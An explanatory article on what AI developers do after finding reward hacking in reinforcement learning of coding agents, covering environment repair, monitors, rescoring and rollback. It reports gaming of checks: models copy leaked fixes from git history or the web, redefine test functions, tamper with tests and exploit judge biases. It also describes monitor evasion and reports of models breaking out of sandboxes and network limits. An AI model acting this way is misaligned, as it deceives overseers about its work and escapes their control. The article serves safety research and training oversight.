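# After reward hacking is found in training: repairing the environment, discarding episodes or penalizing hacks

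## How reinforcement learning rewards coding agents, and how the reward gets cheated

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model so that whatever scored well becomes more likely. AI companies use this method to turn language models into coding agents, which can find and fix a bug in a large codebase with little human help. Sometimes a model finds a way to score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might copy a fix that someone left in the files. Training then makes copying more likely, just as it would a real fix.

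Developers who discover reward hacking partway through a training run can change the task so that the trick no longer earns reward, discard the attempts in which the model cheated, or lower the reward for those attempts. The last two options depend on detecting the cheating, and detectors miss some of it. The main difficulty in choosing between the options is working out what happens to the cheating that detectors miss.

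The problem is older than language models. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent playing CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. It scored 20 percent higher than human players on average without finishing the race.

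### One episode, from task to reward

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) divides a coding agent into two parts, a language model and a harness. The model can only take in text and return text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that carries out the actions. It sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a command. The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. During training, researchers call the model the policy because they treat it as a rule for choosing actions.

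*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang et al., 2026), a system for training coding agents, defines a task as a problem statement, a software repository and a verifier, the program that decides whether the attempt succeeded. Developers usually build such tasks from the public history of open-source projects. They find a resolved bug report, restore the repository to a version before the fix, and keep the tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The agent receives the bug report and the old code, and the tests stay hidden until it has finished.

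Suppose the bug is a date parser that mishandles leap years. The harness starts a fresh sandbox, an isolated container holding only this task's files and tools. The agent finds the parser, reads it, edits a few lines, runs any existing tests, and perhaps edits again. When it stops, the verifier runs the hidden tests on the repository as the agent left it. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. The run from prompt to reward is one episode (also called a rollout or trajectory). The environment is the task together with its files, tools, sandbox and verifier.

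Du and colleagues timed 3,699 training attempts, which lasted about 15 minutes on average, including 36 seconds for verification. In one of their runs, the average number of turns per attempt rose from 47 to 83 over the course of training. The agent receives a single reward at the end of each attempt, which doesn't show which turns mattered or whether the agent cheated.

### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

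To use a reward, the training algorithm needs something to compare it with, since a pass on an easy task means less than a pass on a hard one. An older method trains a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models for mathematics, replaced that second model with a cheaper comparison and named the result Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the baseline. In its simplest form, the advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus that average:

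Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄

Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model wrote during the attempt gets the same advantage, so useful edits and pointless detours become more or less likely together.

A hack gets the largest advantage on tasks where honest attempts fail. If two of eight attempts at the date parser pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If one passing attempt repaired the parser and the other found the published fix and pasted it in, both still get +0.75. If the honest repair had failed too, the average would drop to 0.125. The copied fix would then get +0.875, and the seven honest attempts would each get −0.125, even any that were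 nearly right.

When all eight attempts at a task fail, or all eight pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. In one run by Du and colleagues, such groups made up 44.7 percent of all groups in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4 percent in the last. If one attempt in an otherwise failing group passes by hacking, the advantages are no longer zero and training reinforces the hack.

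The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how much they vary. For the lone pass among eight, this raises the advantage from +0.875 to about +2.6; where half the group passes, it raises it from +0.5 to +1. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticized the division because it gives questions different weights according to their difficulty. The Dr. GRPO variant omits it, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Du and colleagues divide, while Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a family of large models, starts from the undivided advantage for most of its coding tasks, with 16 attempts per task. Dividing doesn't change the sign of the advantage, but it should make a rare hack on a hard task affect training more.

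### Four sources of hacks

Reward hacking means earning high reward in training in a way the developers did not intend, without doing the task. Deciding what counts as a hack takes some judgment. Gui counts it as honest work when an agent browses a project's history with a routine command or remembers a fix from its earlier training. An agent can also receive an undeserved reward because the environment is broken, without exploiting anything. In about 2.5 percent of the tasks they inspected, Du and colleagues found a verifier that wrongly applied the official fix itself, so the reward no longer depended on what the agent had done.

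The hacks that do occur have different origins, and a developer has to know the origin before changing the environment.

In repository tasks, the most obvious way to cheat is to find a leaked solution. The bug was fixed years ago, and the agent may still be able to get the fix. Git, the version-control system that most projects use, stores old and new versions of the code together, and returning a repository to an earlier version does not by itself delete the later ones. Agents can also find the fix on the internet. In a case from *MiMo-V2.6*, an agent assigned to repair a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, installed a newer release and read the corrected source. Before adding defenses, Du and colleagues recorded agents reading the git history at rates between 4.6 and 20.5 percent, and downloading the reference fix at 1.9 percent. The git-history rates probably overstate the cheating,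 because programmers routinely look at a project's history.

Models can search for a leaked answer even when there is none to find. Gui gave nine models 20 difficult tasks in a sandbox with no network access and no later versions of the code, and nearly every model still looked for the answer on some of them. Gui thinks they learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but the records cannot show where the models learned it.

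A second source is a verifier that the agent can alter. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small open model on programming problems and deliberately let its code redefine `run_tests()`, the function that checks the answer. A program could therefore earn the reward by replacing the check instead of solving the problem. The researchers did not prompt the model to do this or show it how, but hacking became dominant in all ten runs without intervention on their standard problems.

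Other tasks have no tests to run. For an essay or a medical answer, developers often use another language model as the judge, and its scores may depend on features unrelated to quality. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, so the model being trained can raise its score by exploiting the bias without improving quality. The researchers deliberately added biases, such as a bonus for certain words or a particular format. When they gave the bonus to answers that praised themselves, a model training on health questions fell from 42.8 to 36.1 on a health benchmark. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

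A milder version occurred in production. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a rise in its models' mentions of goblins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. OpenAI does not specify whether a model or something else computed the score, but the effect on the policy is the one Wang and colleagues describe.

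The remaining source is a task that no honest attempt can pass. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that Gui describes, consists of tasks whose written specification conflicts with their tests. For example, the instructions might ask for a function to round up while a test expects it to round down. An agent that follows the instructions fails, and it can pass only by disregarding them or tampering with the test. Developers also create such tasks by accident. The Xiaomi team looked for tests that enforced requirements absent from the specification, and revised or removed them. These tasks are a bad case under GRPO because every honest attempt scores zero and the first hack to succeed receives all of the positive advantage.

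### Monitors, and what developers can do with them

To find hacks among thousands of episodes, developers use a monitor, a separate detector that flags likely hacks. A monitor can be a simple rule, such as a search for commands that download the project's newer source. It can also be a second language model that reads the episode and gives it a suspicion score, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations (the numbers the policy computes as it works). Wong and colleagues tested the last two. Both produce a score, and developers choose the threshold above which an episode is flagged.

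A monitor's recall is the share of real hacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of honest episodes that it wrongly flags. Suppose 1,000 episodes include 100 hacks, and the monitor has a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. It catches 80 hacks, misses 20, and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 honest episodes, so more than a third of the 125 flagged episodes are honest. If only 10 of the 1,000 episodes were hacks, the same monitor would flag 8 of them along with about 50 honest episodes. Lowering the threshold for flagging an episode catches more hacks but also flags more honest episodes.

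For this reason, researchers often fix the false positive rate first and then compare monitors by recall. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained with rewards for misbehavior, set each monitor's threshold at a 2 percent false positive rate, using successful attempts at the ordinary tasks from before that training. One of its two benchmarks had 187 such attempts, so the threshold depended on only about four episodes.

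Recall also depends on the kind of hack. In another experiment by Wong and colleagues, a model learned to pad short biographies with invented facts. Their probe had caught 68 percent of the bad examples in the data used to build it, but only about 30 percent of the hacks that emerged during training. Recall measured before a run is therefore a weak predictor of how much the monitor will catch later.

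A team that has found a hack can respond in four ways. Repair changes the environment or the verifier so that the hack no longer earns reward, for instance by removing the leaked fix. Discarding, which Wong and colleagues call screening, leaves flagged episodes out of the training update. Zeroing sets the reward of a flagged episode to zero, so that it counts as a failure. Penalizing subtracts reward from a flagged episode, which can put it below an ordinary failure. The last three responses leave unflagged hacks with their full reward, but a successful repair removes that reward too.

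Whichever response a team picks has to reduce hacking while the model still improves at the real task, as Wong and colleagues ask of an intervention. False positives work against that improvement because each one withholds credit from honest work or penalizes it.

The response to reward hacking should also avoid teaching the policy to conceal its hacks. If flagged hacks lose their reward and unflagged ones keep it, training may favor whatever makes a hack hard to flag. Wong and colleagues call it monitor evasion when a policy learns to respond in ways that specifically lower the monitor's accuracy. In 2025, the forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* raised the question of whether training against obvious hacks makes models better at hiding the less obvious ones. A drop in flagged episodes is therefore an ambiguous sign of progress, since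 the policy may have stopped cheating or the monitor may be missing more of its hacks.

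## Confirming a suspected hack and measuring how far it has spread

A hack may first show up as a score that rises too fast. At the AI company Poolside, a model in training gained 20 percent on one coding benchmark over a weekend, with no matching gain on other benchmarks. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) traces the jump to fixes that the model had found in the git history. In other cases the first sign is a change in how the model writes. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed a model in training addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the habit had spread from environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer, and the company rolled back three days of training.

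A team can't identify or count the hacked episodes from signs like these. To do that, it can read suspicious episodes, rescore them with a stricter verifier, work out when the behavior began, look for it in other environments, and then decide what is at fault.

### Reading the flagged episodes

The hardest part of reading an episode is telling a hack from an honest failure, because both can leave the score higher than the work deserves. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) studies the difference with a small bookkeeping task. An agent matches orders to delivery records and sees a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. It can raise the score by deleting unfinished orders or by marking them complete without doing the work.

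In one pair of scripted episodes, each with six orders, the first agent attempted all six and got three wrong. The second did three correctly and deleted the rest. Both scored 1.0 despite completing only half the orders correctly. Kezendirane distinguished the two by replaying each episode, undoing only the suspicious step, and computing the score again. With the deleted orders restored, the second agent's score fell to 0.5. The first agent's score stayed at 1.0 because it had manipulated nothing.

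If a coding agent edited a test, a team can restore the original and run the verifier again. If the agent copied a fix, deleting the copied lines doesn't show whether it could have written its own, so the team can instead block access to the fix and run the tasks again. Jain did this for SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An auditing agent judged that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of its successful solutions. When Jain sealed the git history and restricted internet access, the model's scores dropped sharply, which is independent evidence for the auditor's judgment.

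Language models can do much of the reading, but their judgments need checking. Kezendirane's main test had 14 episodes with attempted exploits and 35 honest failures. With one prompt, a small Llama model caught 13 of the 14 exploits but also flagged 20 of the honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 exploits. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 exploits and wrongly flagged one honest failure. A check with two hand-written rules caught all 14 and also wrongly flagged one honest failure, but Kezendirane wrote the rules for exactly those exploits.

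Kezendirane then scripted a trick that no rule or prompt mentioned, in which the agent padded its list with easy orders. Gemini usually described the padding correctly but flagged none of the 30 episodes. In the repeat test, the Llama model flagged all 25 episodes, but its explanations described actions that never happened. A reviewer therefore learns more by comparing a monitor's explanation with the log than by reading its verdict alone.

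Monitors also have trouble identifying which commands in a log are hacks. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) introduced HackBench, which inserts hacking commands into records of real agent runs and asks monitors to find them. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 65 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol found about 69 percent of the hacking commands (recall), and only 55 percent of the commands it flagged were hacks (precision). A reviewer who reads only the flagged commands will therefore miss many hacks.

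### Rescoring with a stricter verifier

A training run has too many episodes to read, but a second verifier can check them all. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, suggests taking the episodes that the training verifier passed, giving them to a panel of verifiers that the policy never trained against, and reporting the fraction that the panel rejects.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed a similar measure through training. They trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a language model grading each answer against a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. Three stronger models from different companies formed the panel. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit and computed an exploitation rate:

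exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three judges reject ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

Counting only new credits isolates what the model is learning at that point in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the training verifier, the disagreement rate rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Some disagreement is therefore normal even with a good verifier, and a rising rate is better evidence of hacking than a high one.

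In the medical run with the weaker verifier, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, even though performance on a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model per setting, but they saw the same pattern in the exploitation rate with two larger models.

For code, the stricter verifier can be a set of tests the policy has never faced. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, includes an experiment with leaky unit tests in which training reward rose by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy changed by only 0.20. However, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which compared several detectors on programming problems where agents could hardcode the expected answers or edit the tests, found that a model judge was highly effective in clear cases and that held-out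 tests added little to it.

Stricter tests cannot catch hacks in which the agent copies a fix from the project's later history, because the copied code is correct and should pass any fair test of the result. A team that suspects such a leak has to examine how the agent got its answer.

### Dating the start of the hack

A team that knows when a hack started can work out how many training updates reinforced it and which saved versions of the model came before it. Methods for detecting the starting date are hard to evaluate because nobody knows the true date in a real run. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) to provide runs where the date is known. Their experiment with self-praising answers used this setup.

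CHERRL uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric, and the other checks only for a planted feature. The policy trains on the combined reward:

J_biased = J_unbiased + α · b

Here b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The planted features were particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed format. For each feature, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on an instruction-following dataset and another on a health dataset. Six of the eight runs produced hacking. In the other two, the policy never exploited the bonus, possibly because the feature was too rare in its answers.

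The researchers could date the start of the hack because they could see both the biased and unbiased scores. They tracked the average gap between the two scores and the share of top-scoring answers that used the shortcut, and dated the start to the first step where both measures, after smoothing, crossed a threshold. To avoid depending on one choice of threshold, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common date.

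The start dates ranged from step 68 to step 478. Hacking tended to start earlier when the planted feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, probably because ordinary training was already reinforcing it. In one run with the format bonus, the 12 combinations gave start dates from step 301 to step 443, so the hack had no sharp beginning.

Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent the training logs and asked it to find when the hack began. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but not the separate scores from the two judges. It could sample answers, run its own statistics and keep a record of its hypotheses. In successful searches, it compared early answers with late ones, picked out a feature that had become common, and measured how common it was at steps in between until it had narrowed down when the change happened.

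The best version, running on Qwen3.5-plus, detected the hacking in all six runs. Its errors in dating the hacks totaled 120 steps, 82 of them in the gradual format run. The same model inside Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, was off by 198 steps in total. Claude Code running on Anthropic's Opus was off by 274, mostly because it dated the format hack 180 steps too early. A simpler monitor that judged three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps raised no alarm in three of the six runs. A friendly closing line looks harmless in any single answer, so detecting its spread requires comparing answers over time.

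The search has to cover the middle of the run as well as its ends. In a trial with another model, the agent mostly compared the first and last checkpoints and put the start of the hacking at step 631 instead of step 116. The best version averaged about 5 cents per run, so cost is no obstacle to a thorough search.

These results come from a small model with one planted bias at a time. All six runs contained a hack, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise an alarm on a clean run. In one self-praise run, a version of the agent dated the hack to within one step but misdiagnosed it, describing the shortcut as a formatting template.

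### Searching the other environments

A team that has confirmed a hack in one environment has two things to look for in others: the flaw that allowed it and the behavior itself. A pipeline that left later commits in one repository probably left them in others. The behavior can also appear where it isn't rewarded, as the notes to an absent reviewer did. At Poolside, Adams and colleagues found further hacks after they closed the git leak.

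*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes using an automated reviewer to search a coding model's training episodes for seven behaviors that could let an agent pass without properly debugging the code. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut off network access where tasks didn't need it. Overall, 59.99 percent of episodes passed.

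| Behavior | What the agent does | Share of episodes | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Tailors the code to tests or sample inputs it can see | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Repository-history mining | Searches the local git history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Chooses edits by reasoning about hidden tests or the grader | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes test settings, timeouts or dependencies | 8.25% | 41.47% |
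| External fix lookup | Searches outside sources for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtains or applies the fix itself | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Weakens tests or changes expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |

Only the two behaviors that involve finding an existing fix had above-average pass rates. Retrieving the fix itself had the clearest association with passing and was among the rarest behaviors. It occurred in about 4.3% of episodes, and about 72% of those passed, compared with about 60% of episodes overall. Git-history searches were about five times as common, but their pass rate was slightly below average.

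Risky behavior is not proof of a hack. An agent might search the cleaned history, find nothing, and then earn its reward honestly by repairing the bug itself. If a team counted every pass that involved risky behavior as a hack, most of its confirmed cases could be honest work.

A low pass rate doesn't rule out a hack either. Agents may turn to shortcuts when they are stuck, and Gui found that attempts to recover the answer were concentrated on harder tasks. Episodes that tamper with the tests might therefore pass less often than average even if the tampering turned some failures into passes. It would be fairer to compare episodes with and without the suspected behavior on the same task, but the Qwen team's figures pool all tasks.

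A suspicious action can also be a normal part of the task. In one of Gui's tasks, agents had to fix a build failure in FFmpeg, a video-processing project. Every model queried the installed software packages. Gui places this action in the most severe category because it can turn up a newer copy of the source code, but judged it ordinary engineering here because fixing a build means inspecting the build configuration.

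The Qwen team followed its audit with a monitor that applied a token-level penalty to the riskiest behaviors. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer read a sample of new episodes, favoring those that had passed or had triggered the monitor, and added recurring shortcuts to the monitor's list. Reviewing passing episodes that the monitor had not flagged might reveal hacks the team doesn't yet know about.

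### Deciding what is at fault

By this point the team should know what the agent did, but it still has to find out why that earned reward. A leak is the easiest cause to test, because the team can seal it and rerun the tasks to see how much of the score depended on it.

If the team suspects that a verifier is faulty, it can test the verifier on work already known to be correct or incorrect. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a check that takes a correct sequence of actions and makes some changes that keep it correct and others that make it incorrect. The verifier should accept the correct versions and reject the incorrect ones. In a training experiment with an earlier version of that verifier, an agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls. The code overwhelmed the verifier's model judge, and the verifier passed bad work. The developers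 added a check on the style of the output, and the hacking stopped.

A judge can also apply its instructions correctly and still reward worse work. On the medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained using the stronger verifier. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges of the same kind without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4 percent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so a better judge using the same rubric would not have solved the problem.

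The remaining possibility is that the task has no honest solution. The Qwen team found that tasks its model never solved were much more likely to be defective than tasks it often solved. In one, the instruction was only "do-while loop", but the tests also required support for an unrelated operator. Another required a misspelled output message. The team built an AI judge that explores the repository and decides whether the tests match the instructions. When it could also see the official fix, the judge reached 76 percent precision and 87 percent recall against human labels, which is good enough to sort tasks for review. An episode that suddenly passes a task like this should be the first one read.

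### How far to trust a flag

For a full training run, a team has to estimate how many of its monitor's flags are right. Suppose 2 percent of a run's 10,000 episodes are hacks, and the monitor has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. It would correctly flag 180 of the 200 hacks and wrongly flag 490 of the 9,800 other episodes, so about 27 percent of its flags would be right.

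Of 10,000 episodes, 200 are hacks, and the monitor flags 180 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,800 honest episodes, which is 490. Only about 27 percent of the 670 flagged episodes are hacks, because there are 49 honest episodes for every hack.

If the team discards all 670, it loses 5 percent of its honest episodes. That may be acceptable if the lost episodes are a random sample, but it is worse if they come mostly from hard tasks that the model needs to practice. The 20 missed hacks keep their full reward.

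Penalizing episodes based on the same flags does more damage. For each hack that loses reward, almost three honest episodes also lose it, and the policy learns to avoid whatever those honest episodes had in common. For example, if the monitor flags package queries, the policy may stop making them even when a build task needs them. At the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.2 percent for 90 percent of the flags to be correct.

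When the verifier gives only a pass or a fail, the team can easily remove some false flags by ignoring flags on failed episodes, because a hack earns reward by definition. If half of the honest episodes failed and the monitor errs at the same rate on passes and failures, this removes 245 false flags and raises the share of flags that are correct to 42 percent.

Grouping flags by environment also helps. If a monitor had a 5 percent false positive rate and its errors were independent, it would flag five or more of 16 honest attempts at a task only about once in a thousand tasks. But errors are often correlated. A monitor that flagged package queries, for example, could have flagged every attempt at Gui's build task, so someone still has to read the episodes.

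Human reviewers can also dismiss real problems. At Anthropic, automated monitors flagged suspect environments and people decided which flags were right. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It later found that reviewers had in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic doesn't say how often this happened or why.

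One possible reason is that reviewers had come to expect false alarms. That expectation would be reasonable for single episodes in the example above, but flaws in environments seem to be more common. During a month-long freeze on changes, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. If 10 percent of environments are flawed, about two-thirds of the flags from a monitor with the same recall and false positive rate as in the example would be correct.

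Anthropic had already rebuilt its review process during the freeze and required every repaired environment to be recertified before it returned to training. In August 2026, it said it was also tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expected to work more closely with the environments' owners to make detection more precise. In a later update, it said it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove flawed environments, and that monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

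## Continuing, pausing or rolling back the run

By the time a team confirms a hack, the model may have been learning from it for days. Repairing the environment stops later updates from rewarding the hack but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones, so the team also has to decide what to do about the model. It can continue training with a fix, remove the affected environments, pause, or return to a checkpoint (a saved copy) from before the model learned the hack.

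### Why the habit outlasts the reward

Further training can gradually remove a hack, but the pressure against it may be weak. Suppose four of eight attempts at the date parser copy the leaked fix, one repairs the parser honestly and three fail honestly. The average reward is 0.625, so each copied fix gets an advantage of +0.375. The team then deletes the leaked fix. If the next eight attempts follow the same pattern, the four that look for the fix find nothing and fail. The average drops to 0.125 and all seven failures get an advantage of −0.125, so training discourages looking for the fix no more than it discourages an honest mistake. If all eight attempts looked for the fix and failed, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the repaired task.

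Training can even continue to reinforce looking for the fix. If an agent searches, finds nothing and then repairs the parser properly, a positive advantage reinforces the search as well as the repair.

The habit may also have spread to tasks that the repair doesn't touch. The reward that led OpenAI's models to mention goblins applied only when the model had the "Nerdy" personality prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model mentioned goblins more than its predecessor, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

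OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in GPT-5.5's data for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers often take these examples from a model's own outputs, so a habit can return through the data even after the reward that encouraged it is removed. A reward hack could spread in the same way as this quirk of style.

### Continuing with a fix

Continuing the run keeps all the training done so far, and it is probably the only practical response to most hacks, because a large run produces so many. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training language models to work in teams, describes a run with 147 environments. The developers audited between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions every one to three days and merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. If they had returned to an earlier checkpoint for each fix, the run would hardly have advanced.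 Code review missed many types of flaw that later showed up in the policy's attempts, so pausing the run to inspect the code would not have found everything.

The policy may still find another way to cheat. *Avalon-M1* reports removing later commits, which contained the fixes, from the git history in one set of repository tasks. An audit then found that the policy had downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub instead in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The policy might have tried GitHub even if it had never found a fix in the git history, but removing the commits still left a large reward for using GitHub.

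Continuing the run makes the most sense when the team caught the hack early, the behavior hasn't spread to other environments, and attempts at the hack become rarer soon after the fix. The team should count failed attempts too, since a working fix reduces successful hacks even if the policy attempts them as often as before.

A team can also add training that discourages reward hacking. Anthropic reports evidence that environments designed for alignment training can substantially reduce it. This may take less compute than repeating part of a run, but the team has to check that the added training changed the behavior outside those environments.

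If a team keeps a model despite a known fault in its training, it should try to measure the damage. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers, while training several models it later released. Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. OpenAI's tests showed no clear reduction in how useful the reasoning was for monitoring, but the company could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, judged that the evidence removed 80 percent of the added concern about risk. Such tests can support a decision to keep the model, but they cover only the kinds of damage the team thinks to look for.

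### Removing environments

Taking an environment out of training immediately stops it from rewarding the hack, even if nobody knows how to repair the environment yet. But the model loses the honest practice it provided and gets no chance to learn that the hack has stopped working there. These drawbacks are small if the task was broken anyway or if other environments teach the same skill, but larger if the environment was one of few that taught a difficult skill.

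Anthropic removed a large number of environments in April 2026. It had fallen behind in vetting them and had discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. It traced the error to several misconfigurations in the software behind its production environments. While investigating, it also found other problems in code that had accumulated over time.

Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month and overhauled their software. Rewards and environments had to follow an agreed specification. Meanwhile, the people responsible for individual environments tested and fixed them. Anthropic reinstated the flagged environments, which made up more than 10 percent of its production mix, only after they had been repaired and recertified.

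The 10 percent figure includes broken tasks and misconfigurations as well as reward hacking, so we can't tell from it how many environments rewarded cheating. Anthropic also doesn't say that it stopped training during the freeze. The freeze held up about a month of changes to the environments and took the time of everyone who repaired them. That is a lot of delay and work for one leaky task, but a freeze makes sense when many faults come from shared software, because new environments built on that software would inherit the same faults.

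### Pausing

A pause leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives the team time to investigate, repair environments or improve monitoring before the model learns anything more. It also delays the run, and hardware may sit idle unless other work can use it. A pause is easiest to justify when the model could cause harm during training, or when the team can't tell how far the problem extends.

Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The pause followed Anthropic's report in July 2026 that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had built a classifier for its evaluations that blocks attempts to escape or aggressively probe the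 test environment. It modified this classifier for training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. By August 31, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier.

After its models broke out of an evaluation environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI similarly stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new security requirements brought "great cost and delays" to research, and that the expanded monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored.

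In September OpenAI had to stop training again after an agent in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its most advanced models on October 1, with internet access barred, Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

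These pauses were mainly meant to contain the models. A hack that only inflates a coding score would rarely justify stopping a whole run, since the team could remove the affected environment and continue training on the others.

In an interview for *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, criticized "ad hoc decisions to slow down." He wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the leading companies. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a step toward predictability within a single company. OpenAI plans severity thresholds that would determine whether it contains a problem immediately, mitigates it during training, or deals with it before the next run. Setting them in advance should make it harder for a team to talk itself out of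 stopping when a run is expensive and close to a deadline.

### Rolling back and choosing a checkpoint

Rolling back removes what the model learned from the hack, along with everything else it learned after the checkpoint. Anthropic rolled back the reinforcement learning run for Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model was writing notes to an imagined reviewer, and it kept piling on disclaimers and caveats to game a reward intended to encourage honesty.

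Anthropic rolled the model back three days, to a checkpoint from before it had learned these behaviors, and changed the environments to prevent it from learning them again. The notes had already spread, so repairing only the environments where they began might have left the habit in place elsewhere. But a team that rolls back the model without fixing the flaw should expect the hack to return.

The amount of training a team must repeat after a rollback depends mostly on how long the hack went unnoticed. In a hypothetical 40-day run, going back three days means repeating 7.5 percent of the training. If the hack began on day 5 and the team found it on day 35, it would have to repeat 75 percent. Anthropic did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training. If that tendency also began early, removing it by rollback would have meant repeating most of the run.

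To choose a checkpoint, the team needs to estimate when the hack started. The estimate may be loose, as with Wang and colleagues' format hack, where it ranges from step 301 to step 443. If a team with that estimate has reached step 500 and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, returning to step 400 loses 100 steps of training but may keep almost 100 steps in which the hack was already earning reward. Returning to step 300 loses 200 steps but comes before the whole estimated range. The earlier checkpoint is safer unless tests show that the later one is free of the hack.

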